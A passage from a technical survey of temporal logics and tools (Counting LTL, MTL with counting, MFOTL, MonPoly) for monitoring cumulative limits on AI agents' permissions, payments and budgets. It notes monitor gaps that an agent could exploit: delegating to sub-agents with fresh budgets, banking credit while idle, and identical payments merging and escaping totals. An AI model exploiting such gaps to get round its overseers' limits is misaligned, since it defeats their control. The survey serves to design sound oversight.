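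Rule 5 limits each payee to 10,000 dollars in any 24 hours. It has the same difficulty with payees, and its amounts and times are also data values. With a fixed list of payees, amounts in whole dollars and a clock event recorded every minute, there would be only finitely many ways to break the rule, and LTL could state it to the nearest minute. For each payee, the formula would have to cover every combination of amounts that adds up to more than 10,000 dollars.

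### A limit that changes during the run

Suppose a supervisor sets the limit on grants at the start of a run and can raise or lower it later. For each number N, LTL has a formula for "at most N grants", but no single formula works for every N the supervisor might choose.

A short proof uses a generalisation of Wolper's theorem from *The stuttering principle revisited* (Kučera and Strejček, 2005), which uses the nesting depth of a formula's next operators instead of their total number. If the depth is n, the formula has the same truth value whether an event occurs n + 1 times in a row or more, provided that some different event comes later. The result also holds on finite traces, which are what a monitor checks.

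A single formula meant to cover all limits might have next operators nested 50 deep. If the supervisor sets the limit to 60, a run with 60 grants in a row obeys the rule and a run with 61 breaks it, but the formula has the same truth value on both. The same happens with every limit above 50.

What a richer language must provide depends on how the supervisor changes the limit. If the supervisor only moves it up or down by one, the number of grants still available is a balance like that in Rule 3. A raise corresponds to an approval, and each grant uses one unit. If the supervisor types in a number, that number is a data value that the monitor must store and compare with the count.

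LTL is still sufficient if the supervisor must choose the limit from a short list, such as 3, 5 and 10. For each limit, one formula can forbid a further grant when that limit is the most recent setting and the agent has reached it. The since operator can identify the most recent setting.

The wording of the rule matters if the limit can fall. Under a rule that the number of grants must never exceed the current limit, a supervisor who lowers the limit from 10 to 5 after seven grants causes a violation, although the agent did nothing. A rule that forbids further grants while the count is at or above the limit avoids this.

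### The average in Rule 6

Rule 6 requires the average number of permissions held to be five or below, which means h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ ≤ 5n after every event. The right side minus the left is a credit. Each event adds five to it and subtracts the number of permissions the agent then holds. The agent breaks the rule when the credit falls below zero.

An agent that holds no permissions gains five units of credit with every event, so its credit has no upper limit. After 1,000 such events, its credit is 5,000 and it can obtain 104 permissions in a row, compared with nine at the start of a run. The longer the agent goes without permissions, the more it can then obtain in a row, and a monitor needs a different state for each maximum. Therefore, no finite automaton can monitor Rule 6, and no LTL formula can state it.

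This rule requires harder arithmetic than Rule 3. A monitor for Rule 3 only adds or subtracts one at each event, but a monitor for this rule must subtract the number of permissions currently held, which is a stored number that varies from run to run.

If Rule 6 limited the average over only the last 100 events, LTL could in principle express it. There would be finitely many cases, since the 100 holdings could total at most 500. The limit would also stop the agent from building up credit during a long idle period.

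### If every real computer is finite

One can object that these proofs rely on machines that don't exist. A real monitor typically stores a balance in 64 bits, which can take 2⁶⁴ values, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. If we cap the balance in Rule 3 at the largest of these values, the rule has a finite, counter-free automaton and so an LTL formula. The capped rule differs from the original only after the agent has collected more unused approvals than the cap, which would take about 585 years even at a billion approvals per second.

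The objection matters in practice when runs are short. If the operator ends every run after 200 events, balances above 100 make no difference, because too few events remain to use them up. A program can then generate an LTL formula for Rule 3 from about 20,000 short definitions, one for each combination of current balance and number of events left. Each definition specifies how the next event changes the balance and refers to a definition with one fewer event left.

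When the balance is kept in an eight-byte counter and can use its full 64-bit range, a formula for the rule exists but is too large to write down. Let N be the cap on the balance. After N approvals, a run of N high-risk actions obeys the rule and a run of N + 1 breaks it. By the theorem of Kučera and Strejček, a formula built from next and until can have different truth values on these two traces only if its next operators are nested at least N deep. At one byte per level, the formula would fill 18 million terabytes. Storing repeated parts only once doesn't help, because each level of nesting is a different subformula. Past operators can at most halve the nesting, by counting outwards from an event in the middle.

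This enormous size comes from the notation. LTL and first-order logic can express exactly the same properties, but an LTL formula may need nesting exponential in the size of the first-order formula. *An Until Hierarchy for Temporal Logic* gives, for each k, a property that needs k + 1 nested until operators in LTL but has a first-order formula whose size grows only with the logarithm of k. Lodaya and Sreejith remark that practitioners already know that a binary counter adds little overhead to a model-checking procedure. An engineer who has such a counter gains nothing from knowing that an equivalent LTL formula exists.

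The objection is stronger if systems have names. Suppose every system has a 64-bit identifier, and the formula has one proposition for each bit. Three well-chosen bits are enough to tell any four different identifiers apart, because one bit splits the four into two groups and two more can separate the identifiers within each group. The agent has therefore used at most three systems if and only if, for every choice of three bits, its grants contain at most three of the eight possible patterns. There are 41,664 ways to choose three bits, and for each choice the formula must forbid 70 sets of four patterns, so it needs about 2.9 million short conditions. A program could write this formula for Rule 4, but it would be too long for a person to usefully read.

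This trick doesn't help with Rule 5, which requires adding up payments to the same payee. LTL has no operator that compares the identifiers of two events an unknown distance apart, so the direct formula needs a separate case for each of the 2⁶⁴ possible payees.

### Causes and repairs

In the table, "none" means that LTL can state the rule as it stands. The repairs leave the wording of the rules unchanged.

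| Rule | Why LTL cannot state it | Least addition that repairs it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. At most three grants in the run | none | none |
| 2. At most three permissions held at once | none | none |
| 3. High-risk actions never outnumber approvals | The balance has no upper limit | One counter that goes up and down |
| 4. Permissions on at most three systems | Nobody lists the systems in advance | A way to store three names and compare them with new ones |
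| 5. At most 10,000 dollars per payee in 24 hours | Nobody lists the payees, amounts and times in advance | Variables for payees, and sums over a time window |
| 6. At most five permissions held on average | The credit has no upper limit | Counters that can be added to one another, or an operator for averages |

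## The case for logics that count, add and average

When ordinary code does the counting, as in AgentLTL, software that analyses the rules cannot determine what they count. Several research groups have designed logics that put the arithmetic inside the formula, so that software can analyse it and a rule stays short however large its limit is. Some of these logics only shorten what LTL can already state. Others can state Rule 3, which compares two growing totals, or Rule 6, which limits an average.

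### An until operator that counts

Laroussinie and colleagues' Counting LTL has an until operator, φ U[C] ψ, where C is a condition on counts. The formula is true if ψ is true now or later, φ is true at every event from now until then, and C holds for the counts over those events. A basic condition compares a weighted sum of counts with a number, as in #read + 3·#export ≥ 11, where #read is the number of reads. The weights and the number must be positive integers. Conditions can be combined with "and", "or" and "not". F[C] ψ is short for true U[C] ψ.

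The authors' example concerns two processes that share a resource which only one of them may use at a time:

G (req₁ → F[#cs₂ ≤ 5] cs₁)

Here req₁ means that process 1 requests the resource, and cs₁ and cs₂ mean that process 1 or process 2, respectively, is using it. After each request, process 1 must eventually get the resource, and process 2 may use it at most five times in between. The sequence req₁, cs₂, cs₂, cs₁ meets this requirement because process 2 uses the resource only twice before process 1 gets it. If process 2 uses it six times first, nothing that happens later can meet the requirement for that request, because every later cs₁ comes after at least six uses by process 2.

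Rule 1 becomes `¬F[#g ≥ 4] true`, and the risk budget of 10 points becomes `¬F[#read + 3·#export ≥ 11] true`. Laroussinie and colleagues define the logic on infinite traces, so the fourth grant is always followed by an event at which the count includes it. The logic can also count events that meet a temporal condition. For example, `#(export ∧ ¬X log)` counts exports not immediately followed by a log entry, so one short formula can limit unlogged exports to three.

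Positive sums make rules shorter but add no power, since LTL can lower the limit step by step at each counted event. Subtraction does add power, because it can express Rule 3, which has no LTL formula. If C may contain differences, the rule is

¬F[#h − #p ≥ 1] true

where h is a high-risk action and p an approval. The price is that no algorithm can decide satisfiability for every formula with subtraction.

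For Rule 2, subtraction only shortens the formula. A count starts at the event where the formula is evaluated, so under ¬F[#g − #r ≥ 4] true, where r is a revocation, an agent can offset later grants by first "revoking" permissions it never had. The formula ¬F F[#g − #r ≥ 4] true starts a count at every event, so it forbids a net gain of four permissions over any stretch of the trace, as Rule 2 requires.

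### Counting back to the last reset

A monitor knows only what has already happened, so a count over the past suits it better. Du, Liu and Tiu, in *Trace-Length Independent Runtime Monitoring of Quantitative Policies in LTL*, add a counting quantifier to a version of LTL that has only past operators. They write it as Cx:⟨φ, ψ⟩.θ, and one can evaluate it at any event in three steps:

1. Go back to the most recent event at which φ, the reset condition, was true, or to the start of the trace if there was none.
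2. Count the events from there up to now at which ψ was true, and call the result x.
3. Check θ, a formula that may use x in arithmetic.

Their example is a bank's server that disables an account after three wrong passwords in a row. With cp for a correct password and wp for a wrong one, the main part of the rule is H(Cx:⟨cp, wp⟩. x < 3), where H means "at every event so far". On the trace they give, x takes these values:

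| Event | 1: wrong | 2: correct | 3: wrong | 4: wrong | 5: correct | 6: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The user enters four wrong passwords, but x never reaches three, so the account stays open. If the fifth password had also been wrong, x would have reached three and the rule would have been broken.

If the trace contains only passwords, LTL can state this rule with an operator Y for "at the previous event": H ¬(wp ∧ Y(wp ∧ Y wp)). Du and colleagues' version has an extra Y before the first wp. This version forbids any event that follows two wrong passwords in a row, so it rejects the fifth event of their example. Such mistakes are easy to make when operators are nested, and larger limits need more nesting. The formula is also longer if other events can come between two passwords.

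A formula can do without the reset condition by counting only the wrong passwords entered when the number of correct passwords so far was the same as it is now. But a reset makes it simpler to limit what happens within one session. Du and colleagues wrote such limits to detect malicious Android apps, for instance at most five text messages or 200 internet connections in a single run of an app. Another of their policies limits how many child processes an app may start. They wrote it with RageAgainstTheCage in mind, an exploit that gained full control of a phone by starting child processes, each harmless alone, until their number triggered a flaw in the system. Du and colleagues call their limits rough estimates. Their experiments did not cover the resets in these policies because the test platform could not detect when an app started or stopped.

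The arithmetic in θ can involve more than one count. Rule 3 becomes H(Cx:⟨false, h⟩. Cy:⟨false, p⟩. x ≤ y), where the reset condition "false" means that the counts never restart. If x counts grants and y counts the times a supervisor has raised the limit by one, x ≤ 3 + y sets a limit that changes during the run. The logic also allows computable functions on integers, so it can express the rule that a person must review every third payment by testing the remainder when x is divided by three. A monitor can check many rules that use a single count in constant memory, but comparing two counts may need memory that grows.

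### Counts inside a time window

A company may want to limit grants per hour instead of grants per run. This requires a time for each event and a logic that measures time. Metric temporal logic (MTL) attaches an interval to the until operator, so F[0,1] φ means that φ is true at some event within the next time unit. Madnani, Krishna and Pandya (2015), in *Metric Temporal Logic with Counting*, add an operator that requires at least n events of some kind in an interval measured from now. With one hour as the time unit, "at most three grants in any hour" is

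G ¬C⁴[0,1] grant

where C⁴[0,1] grant means that at least four grants occur between now and one hour from now.

Suppose an agent obtains permissions at 9:00, 9:25, 9:50, 10:05 and 10:20. Neither clock hour contains more than three grants, but the hour that starts at 9:25 contains four, so the grant at 10:20 breaks the rule. Checking only the hours that start at a grant is enough, because any hour with four grants still contains all four if it is moved to start at the first of them.

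A total over the whole run counts every permission granted, whereas an hourly window stops counting each one after an hour, even if the agent still has it. The window therefore limits how fast the agent gains permissions. An agent that collects three every 61 minutes obtains 72 in a day without breaking the rule. A window suits harm that comes from speed, such as a flood of messages. It offers little protection if the harm persists, as it does when an agent keeps permissions or has already read confidential data.

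Limits within a time window are also harder to state than limits on a total. The MTL formula grant ∧ F(0,1](grant ∧ F(0,1] grant), where the round bracket excludes the present moment, does not require all three grants to fall within an hour. Each F measures an hour from its own starting point, so the last grant may come almost two hours after the first. Hunter (2012), in *The expressiveness of MTL with counting*, notes that MTL cannot state "n times in the next time unit" if its intervals start and end at whole numbers. He proves that with counting operators added, MTL can state everything that first-order logic can about order and whole-number distances in time. Ho and Madnani (2024), in *When Do You Start Counting?*, give an example from outside AI, a computer that may switch between tasks at most k times in every M time units.

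Windows that start later need even more care. Suppose a rule refers to three exports between two and three hours from now. An automaton that counts to three and checks only the time of the third export accepts exports after 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 hours, although only the last is inside the window. Ho and Madnani show that operators for windows starting now can also express later windows, but only through a more complicated translation than earlier researchers had assumed.

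Madnani and colleagues also add a count to MTL's until operator. In their exercise bicycle example, the rider pedals slowly for one kilometre, or 1,000 odometer pulses, and must finish between one and two minutes after the start. The rider then pedals fast for three minutes. The count determines when one phase ends and the next begins. They prove that neither of their two operators can replace the other.

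Some rules need to limit total time. Counting grants does not distinguish an agent that holds payment rights for two minutes from one that holds them all day, since each has received one grant. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, count the time steps within an interval at which a property is true and compare the total with a threshold. They apply this to a small power grid and an artificial pancreas. A company could use it to limit an agent's payment rights to a total of 30 minutes a day.

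### Averages and accumulated sums

Frequency logics relax "always" to "nearly always". *On Frequency LTL in Probabilistic Systems* (Forejt and Krčál, 2015) studies a logic in which Gᵖ φ means that φ holds with a frequency of at least p. The logic is meant for systems where random failures are acceptable if they are rare. With p = 0.99, a company could require its agent to log at least 99% of its actions.

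However, this operator measures the frequency over an entire infinite run, so the formula, like a limit on a long-run average, has no bad prefix, and the system's operator can't use it to decide when to intervene. A percentage operator that looks backwards avoids this problem. *A Linear Temporal Logic of Frequencies on Finite Series of Events* (Antonelli, Buda and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier logic with such an operator, which compares the share of past events that satisfy φ with a threshold. Under "always", it can express the rule that at most 10% of the events so far took place while the agent held more than five permissions.

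That comes close to Rule 6, but a share treats six permissions and sixty alike. Rule 6 requires a sum of numbers. Boker, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal specifications with accumulative values*, add conditions on Sum(v) and Avg(v), the total and average of a numeric variable v from the start of the run until now. If h is the number of permissions the agent holds, Rule 6 is

G (Avg(h) ≤ 5)

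Rule 3 is just as short. It becomes G (Sum(v) ≥ 0), where v is 1 at an approval, −1 at a high-risk action and 0 otherwise. It is closely related to Rule 6, since setting v to 5 − h turns Sum(v) into Rule 6's credit. The logic also lets a formula control when values accumulate, so that it can, for instance, limit the average wait between a request and a grant. These accumulated sums make LTL undecidable, as subtraction does in Counting LTL.

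### From a verdict to a margin

The formulas above contain numbers but return only true or false, whereas formulas in quantitative languages return a number. In *Linear Temporal Logic for Regular Cost Functions*, Kuperberg introduces a formula φ U≤N ψ, in which φ may fail at most N times before ψ occurs. Its value is the smallest N that makes it true, so no limit has to be chosen in advance. For example, the value of ¬grant U≤N logout is the number of grants before the first logout, which is two on the trace grant, read, grant, logout.

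Kuperberg's theory is mainly about whether such values stay bounded. It treats two measures as equivalent if they are bounded on the same sets of traces, so the number of grants is equivalent to twice that number plus five. This is enough to ask whether the number of grants in a system's runs has an upper limit, but a company with a limit of three needs the exact number. Kuperberg's translation of formulas into automata with counters does preserve exact values.

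Signal temporal logic, which engineers use for physical quantities such as temperature, has a similar measure called robustness. It is positive if the signal satisfies the formula and negative if the signal violates it, and its size reflects how far the signal is from the boundary between the two. Chen and colleagues also define robustness for cumulative time. *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2015) introduces operators that average robustness over time, and uses them to express how promptly a system responds as well as whether it meets a deadline.

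A number helps an overseer mainly by distinguishing cases that share a verdict. Under Rule 1, a monitor with three verdicts reports "inconclusive" both for an agent that has received no permissions and for one that has received three. Their margins are three and zero, so the second agent's next grant would break the rule. A supervisor responsible for 50 agents can look first at those with the smallest margins. A margin also shows which actions are still possible. If 2,000 dollars remain for a supplier, a 3,000-dollar payment can't go through, although no rule has been broken yet.

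Antonelli and colleagues develop this for runs of known length that have to reach a target share. Their logic can separately express whether the share so far meets the target, whether the completed run can still meet it, and how likely that is. In their example, an image generator has to produce six pictures of engineers, three of men and three of women. If the first three show men, the target is still attainable, but only if the next three all show women. If the first four show men, the target is unattainable, even though two pictures remain. If each picture independently has a 25% chance of showing a woman, the chance of success after three men is 0.25³, or one in 64. The target is still attainable at that point, but a supervisor who knew the probability would intervene.

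A large margin isn't always reassuring, though. Under Rule 6, agents that have built up credit during a long idle period have the largest margins. A supervisor who ranked agents by margin would give the least attention to the agent with the most freedom to act.

### Several budgets at once

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) uses margins of this kind to control AI agents. It opens with a report of two agents that asked each other for clarification in a loop for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. No single message was a problem, and the system had no limit on the total.

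A contract in their framework has seven parts: the inputs, the required output, the tools the agent may use, its resource budgets, its time limit, the criteria for success and the conditions for stopping. For example, the budgets might be 100,000 tokens (the units of text that a language model processes), 50 calls to outside services and 10 rounds of work. The run ends when the agent uses up any one of these budgets, even if it has some of the others left.

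The monitor divides each amount used by its budget and reports the largest fraction. If the agent has used 40,000 tokens, 45 calls and three rounds, the fractions are 40%, 90% and 30%, so the monitor reports 90%. Ye and Tan suggest a warning at 80%. They also propose telling the agent how much of each budget is left so that it can adapt, but they don't rely on its cooperation. Software outside the agent checks the totals after each action and stops the run if necessary.

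An agent could get around a limit by delegating work to other agents, each with a new budget. The framework prevents this by requiring that the budgets an agent hands out total no more than its own. Ye and Tan suggest keeping 10 to 15% in reserve, and any budget left when an agent finishes returns to a common pool.

They tested the framework in four experiments. In the largest, one agent wrote programs and another tested them and asked for revisions. The pair attempted 70 programming problems twice, once with a contract of 50,000 tokens and three rounds and once with up to six rounds and no token limit. With the contract, average use fell 90%, from 34,606 tokens to 3,461, and the variance was 525 times lower. The pair solved 37 problems with the contract and 42 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

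The average under contract was far below the limit of 50,000 tokens, so the token budget can rarely have stopped a run. The lower limit on rounds and the messages about remaining budget probably explain more of the reduction. Without a contract, the standard deviation was about 73,000 tokens, twice the average, so a few runs that used very many tokens must account for much of the difference. A limit on totals is meant to prevent such runs, but the experiment doesn't show which part of the contract prevented them.

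The other experiments had smaller effects:

| Task | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Research reports on 50 topics by three agents | With and without budgets | No agent handed out more than its own budget. Quality varied 26.7 times less with budgets, but only 1.4 times less without one failed run. |
| 24 crisis messages | With and without a quality threshold and a limit on rounds | 23% fewer tokens at similar quality. One agent without limits never submitted an answer. |
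| 50 logic puzzles | Time limits of 30, 60 and 90 seconds, with more reasoning allowed at each step | 70%, 76% and 86% solved |

In the research experiment, one agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. The monitor can count a call's tokens only after the call ends, so a single long call can exceed the budget. Limits on the number of calls don't have this problem, because the monitor can count each call before it starts.

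Agent Contracts is good evidence that limits on totals are useful, but weaker evidence that companies need a counting logic. All its resource budgets are fixed limits on amounts that only grow, so LTL could in principle state them, and the implementation uses ordinary counters. The experiments measured cost and quality, and none tested whether budgets prevent an agent from collecting dangerous permissions. A formal language would still have helped in one place, where two of the framework's rules conflict. The framework requires use to stay at or below the budget but also classifies a contract as violated when use reaches the budget, so an agent that makes exactly 50 of its 50 permitted calls both obeys and violates its contract. Software that checks formulas for contradictions could have found this.

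### When harmless acts pay for grave ones

A rule that limits a single sum lets an agent trade one kind of act for another, which the rule's author may not want. Under the risk budget reads + 3 × exports ≤ 10, an agent that reads no customer records can export three files, so avoiding a minor act lets it commit a serious one. The balances in Rules 3 and 6 allow similar trades.

Separate limits for each kind of event prevent the exchange. A company could allow ten reads and one export, and unused reads would then not buy a second export. Counting LTL can state both limits in one formula:

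¬F[#read ≥ 11 ∨ #export ≥ 2] true

The "or" is essential because "and" would forbid only runs that exceed both limits. The budgets in Agent Contracts work the same way. The monitor uses the largest fraction, not an average, so an almost untouched budget can't mask one that is nearly exhausted. A company can also keep a single sum and give a weight above the limit to any act that must never happen.

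An agent with ten separate limits of 20 can take 200 actions in total, which may be too many, so a company may want an overall limit as well. Separate limits also would not stop the agent that could pay a supplier and delete the record, since it received only one permission of each kind. A short LTL formula can forbid that combination if somebody has identified it in advance.

Sorting events into kinds doesn't help if events of the same kind differ greatly in size. A limit on the number of payments can't distinguish ten payments of 10 dollars from ten of 10,000 dollars. A rule that can must add up the amounts, and to protect against fraud by one supplier, it must keep a separate total for each payee.

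## The case for first-order temporal logic with sums over data

Ten payments of 2,000 dollars may be routine if they go to ten suppliers, and fraud if they all go to one. The number of payments and the total are the same in both cases, so a rule that only counts payments or adds up their amounts cannot distinguish them. Supporters of first-order temporal logic conclude that a rule on accumulation must specify whose total it limits. This requires variables that range over payees, customers and systems, including those unknown when the company adopted the rule.

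*Monitoring of temporal first-order properties with aggregations* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2015) presents a language for prohibitions on accumulation. Its first example is a bank's rule that no user may withdraw more than 10,000 dollars in 31 days. The language extends metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL), which adds variables and time intervals to temporal operators, with the sums, counts and averages found in database languages.

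### Events as rows of tables

MFOTL replaces LTL's propositions, which are true or false at each event, with predicates that each have a table at each event. For example, pay(i, p, a) means "payment number i gives payee p the amount a". If an agent's third payment gives a supplier called Arden 3,000 dollars, the table for pay at that event has one row, (3, Arden, 3000). The table is empty at an event without payments and has five rows when a single tool call pays five suppliers. Each table is finite, but its entries can be any data values.

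The quantifiers ∀p and ∃p mean "for every p" and "for some p". Each event has a timestamp, and temporal operators can have a time interval, as in metric temporal logic. O[0,24h) φ is true if φ is true now or was true at some event less than 24 hours ago. The round bracket excludes an event exactly 24 hours ago.

A formula whose variables have no quantifier yields a table of all the values that make it true. For example, O[0,24h) pay(i, p, a) yields all payments from the last 24 hours. An aggregation then turns one table into another:

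s ← SUM a; p φ

This takes the table for φ, groups its rows by p, and adds up column a within each group. The result has one row per payee, with that payee's total s. CNT (count), AVG, MIN and MAX work the same way. Without "; p", there is a single result for the whole table. Basin and his co-authors modelled these operators on SQL, the standard database language, where the same grouping is called GROUP BY.

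### Rule 4 with and without a count

Rule 4 allows permissions on at most three systems. Let grant(s) mean that the agent obtains a permission on system s, and let Y again mean "at the previous event". A grant concerns a new system if this formula is true:

new = ∃s (grant(s) ∧ ¬Y O grant(s))

The rule forbids a fourth such event:

G ¬(new ∧ Y O (new ∧ Y O (new ∧ Y O new)))

This is the LTL formula for Rule 1 read backwards in time, with "new" in place of "grant". Grants on systems A, B, C and A make "new" true three times, while grants on A, B, C and D make it true four times. First-order logic adds only the comparison between the current system and earlier ones, which LTL cannot make for systems unless they are listed in advance.

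A count gives a formula that stays short for any limit:

G ∀n ((n ← CNT s O grant(s)) → n ≤ 3)

### Rule 5 on six payments

As a formula, Rule 5 is

G ∀p ∀s ((s ← SUM a; p O[0,24h) pay(i, p, a)) → s ≤ 10,000)

In English, it reads "At every event and for every payee, the payments to that payee in the last 24 hours add up to at most 10,000 dollars." Suppose an agent makes six payments to two suppliers, Arden and Brook. The last two columns show the totals that the aggregation computes at each payment:

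| i | Time | Payee | Amount | Arden's total | Brook's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday 09:00 | Arden | 4,000 | 4,000 | no row |
| 2 | Monday 11:00 | Brook | 6,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| 3 | Monday 16:00 | Arden | 3,000 | 7,000 | 6,000 |
| 4 | Tuesday 08:00 | Arden | 3,000 | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| 5 | Tuesday 12:00 | Brook | 5,000 | 6,000 | 5,000 |
| 6 | Tuesday 15:00 | Arden | 5,000 | 11,000 | 5,000 |

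Payment 4 brings Arden's total exactly to the limit, which the rule allows. By Tuesday noon, payments 1 and 2 are more than 24 hours old and no longer count. Brook's total is therefore 5,000 dollars, although Brook has received 11,000 in all. At payment 6, Arden's total is the sum of payments 3, 4 and 6, the oldest of which is 23 hours old. That sum is 11,000 dollars, so the violation occurs on Tuesday at 15:00.

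None of these three payments exceeds 5,000 dollars, and removing any one of them would leave Arden's total at 8,000 or less. A check on individual payments would therefore not stop any of them. Daily totals would also miss the violation, because Arden received 7,000 dollars on Monday and 8,000 on Tuesday. A single total for both suppliers would raise a false alarm at payment 3, when it would reach 13,000 dollars although neither supplier was over its limit.

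The monitor evaluates the negation of the rule, so it looks for payees whose total exceeds 10,000 dollars. At payment 6, it finds the row (11,000, Arden), which shows the supervisor who received too much and what the total was.

### Keeping every table finite

The monitor has to work with the negation because the rule itself would produce an infinite table. Without its quantifiers, the rule has the form "if p's total is s, then s is at most 10,000". Infinitely many pairs of p and s satisfy this, because it holds whenever s is not p's total. The negation, "p's total is s, and s is more than 10,000", produces a table with at most one row per payee.

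Basin and colleagues therefore restrict how formulas may combine their parts. Broadly, a negated part must be joined to another part that already supplies values for its variables. In grant(s) ∧ ¬Y O grant(s), the current grant supplies s, and the monitor only has to check whether s was granted earlier. On its own, ¬Y O grant(s) would yield every possible system on which the agent had no earlier grant. Similarly, the equation z = x + y can introduce z once x and y are known, but x = y · y cannot introduce y, because the monitor would have to solve the equation. Basin and colleagues prove that every formula within these restrictions has a finite table at each event.

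The restriction can reject a formula that looks harmless. *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) gives the example of a company that requires a manager to approve each published report within six days. If the formula leaves the manager as a free variable, its negation yields each unapproved report paired with every possible manager who did not approve it. That table is infinite, although the company only needs to know the report. Placing "for some manager" inside the condition avoids this. MonPoly shows which part of a formula caused the rejection and why, but *A Variety of Request-Response Specifications* (2025) still describes the cause of such rejections as hard to work out.

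MonPoly allows infinitely many possible payees and requires only that each table it stores be finite. Rules 4 and 5 need only finite tables. *Reelay* (2026), which presents a competing tool, misdescribes this requirement when it objects that MonPoly restricts quantifiers to finite domains. *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2008) shows how to remove the requirement by representing infinite tables as automata, but the MonPoly developers describe the extra computing time as significant.

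### Two equal payments

A table in MFOTL is a set, so identical rows merge into one. If the log recorded only payees and amounts, without payment numbers, Arden's two payments of 3,000 dollars would be the same row, (Arden, 3000), at payment 6. The total would be 3,000 + 5,000 = 8,000 dollars, and the monitor would miss the violation. An agent could pay Arden 3,000 dollars every hour, and those payments would still total 3,000 dollars.

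Basin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a customer, Bob, who withdraws 9 dollars and 3 dollars on day 5 and another 3 dollars on day 8. Their formula gives a total of 12 dollars instead of 15. They introduce the language with this same formula, so the mistake is easy to make. In their later examples, they add the timestamp to each row, which keeps the two withdrawals of 3 dollars separate.

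If the clock counts only seconds, two payments in the same second have the same timestamp. MonPoly has another predicate, tp(i), which is true when i is the number of the current event. But tp(i) can't distinguish the payments if one tool call pays Arden 3,000 dollars twice, because both belong to the same event. A separate identifier for each payment solves both problems. It also prevents double counting if software records the same payment again after a network failure, because the two records have the same identifier and merge.

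Letting tables contain duplicate rows, as SQL does, would avoid merging. Basin and his co-authors rejected this because it leaves the meaning of the logical connectives unclear. If a row occurs twice in the table for φ and three times in the table for ψ, it could occur three or five times in the table for "φ or ψ". Depending on the choice, some standard laws of logic no longer hold, and negation causes even greater difficulties. Merging is useful for Rule 4, which counts each system only once.

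### Groups that have no rows

Grouping can cause another error. Before Brook's first payment, the table of totals has no row for Brook, not even one with a total of zero. This is harmless under an upper limit, but it matters when a rule compares two grouped totals. Suppose a company wants Rule 3 to hold for each system separately, so that high-risk actions on a system never outnumber the approvals for it. An engineer might write

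(x ← CNT i; s O risk(i, s)) ∧ (y ← CNT j; s O approve(j, s)) → x ≤ y

where i and j number the actions and approvals. If nobody has approved anything on a system, the second count has no row for it. The condition before the arrow is then false, so the rule holds however many high-risk actions the agent takes there. The formula therefore misses the agents that act without any approval at all.

A second rule closes this gap by requiring that some approval for the system precede every high-risk action on it. An example policy from Basin and colleagues has the same weakness. It forbids withdrawals by customers whose accounts have been overdrawn all week, but it doesn't apply to a customer who has never made a deposit. The original Rule 3 doesn't have this weakness because a count without grouping returns zero for an empty table.

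### Limits that arrive as data

Basin and colleagues tested how well the language suits real policies by writing six rules against fraud. In one of them, each user sets their own withdrawal limit and can change it at any time. The following formula finds user u's current limit m:

(¬∃k limit(u, k)) S limit(u, m)

It means that u set the limit to m at some point and has not set any limit since. The rule then compares u's total with m instead of a fixed number. The same method works when a supervisor types in a new limit on grants during a run, which LTL cannot express.

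Other policies in the set use one aggregation inside another. One limits the average number of withdrawals per user over 31 days, so it first counts withdrawals for each user and then averages the counts. Rule 6 needs the same structure:

G ∀v ((v ← AVG h O((h ← CNT q held(q)) ∧ tp(i))) → v ≤ 5)

Here held(q) means that the agent has obtained permission q and nobody has revoked it since. The inner part counts the permissions held at each event, and the outer part averages these counts. The formula needs tp(i) because otherwise all the events at which the agent held, say, four permissions would merge into one. Rules 1, 2 and 3 require only counts, so this one language can state all six rules.

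A database query can also state many of these policies, and the comparison by Basin and colleagues does not always favour logic. The 10,000-dollar rule takes two short statements in CQL, a query language for event streams with a built-in sliding window. CQL is harder to use when a rule needs more than a window that ends now. For the limit set by each user, they had to encode the order of events by hand using timestamps. They also found that CQL cannot directly check whether a condition held throughout a window, such as an account staying overdrawn all week. The evidence is limited because they chose the six policies themselves, all from fraud detection.

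A simpler alternative is to run a separate copy of an ordinary counter for each payee. *From Complex Event Processing to Simple Event Processing* (Hallé, 2017) calls this a slice query and gives the example of analysing each hospital patient's data separately. Separate counters are enough for Rule 5, because one payee's total never affects another's, but not for Rule 4, which limits the number of different systems and therefore requires combining information from all the copies. An average over users also requires combining information in this way.

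### What MonPoly, VeriMon and DejaVu can express

Three tools implement first-order temporal logic. Kekatos and colleagues ran all three on recorded agent traces, using rules about the order of events, without sums.

MonPoly supports variables, time windows, arithmetic and aggregation, so it can express Rules 4 and 5. It also has operators for the future, but each one must have a deadline, because otherwise the monitor could wait forever for an approval that never comes. None of the six rules refers to the future, so MonPoly can evaluate them as soon as an event arrives.

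MonPoly's developers demonstrate it on a short log with a limit of 10,000 dollars over 30 days. Alice withdraws 6,000 dollars on day 10 and again on day 30, and MonPoly reports her total of 12,000. Charlie withdraws 2,000 dollars on day 20 and 9,000 on day 60, which MonPoly correctly accepts. However, the formula they explain uses the window [0,30), while the one they give MonPoly uses [0,30]. Only the second adds together withdrawals made exactly 30 days apart, so an engineer has to test the boundary as well as typical cases.

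VeriMon is a monitor of the same family with a machine-checked proof of correctness. *Formalization of an Optimized Monitoring Algorithm for Metric First-Order Dynamic Logic* (Dardinier, Heimes and colleagues, 2020) verifies it for a language that combines variables, time limits and aggregation with regular expressions, which can also express cyclic patterns such as a review of every third payment. The proof guarantees that the monitor evaluates a formula correctly, but not that the formula expresses the rule the company intended. If an engineer leaves out the payment number, VeriMon will merge equal payments, as the logic prescribes.

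DejaVu handles first-order formulas about the past. It represents sets of data values as binary decision diagrams, which compactly store large sets of bit strings. *First-order temporal logic monitoring with BDDs* explains that the values need not be bounded or known in advance. DejaVu can therefore express the version of Rule 4 that uses "new" instead of a count. Rule 5 also needs a time window and a sum, and Kekatos and colleagues note that DejaVu supports time windows only with a separate extension.

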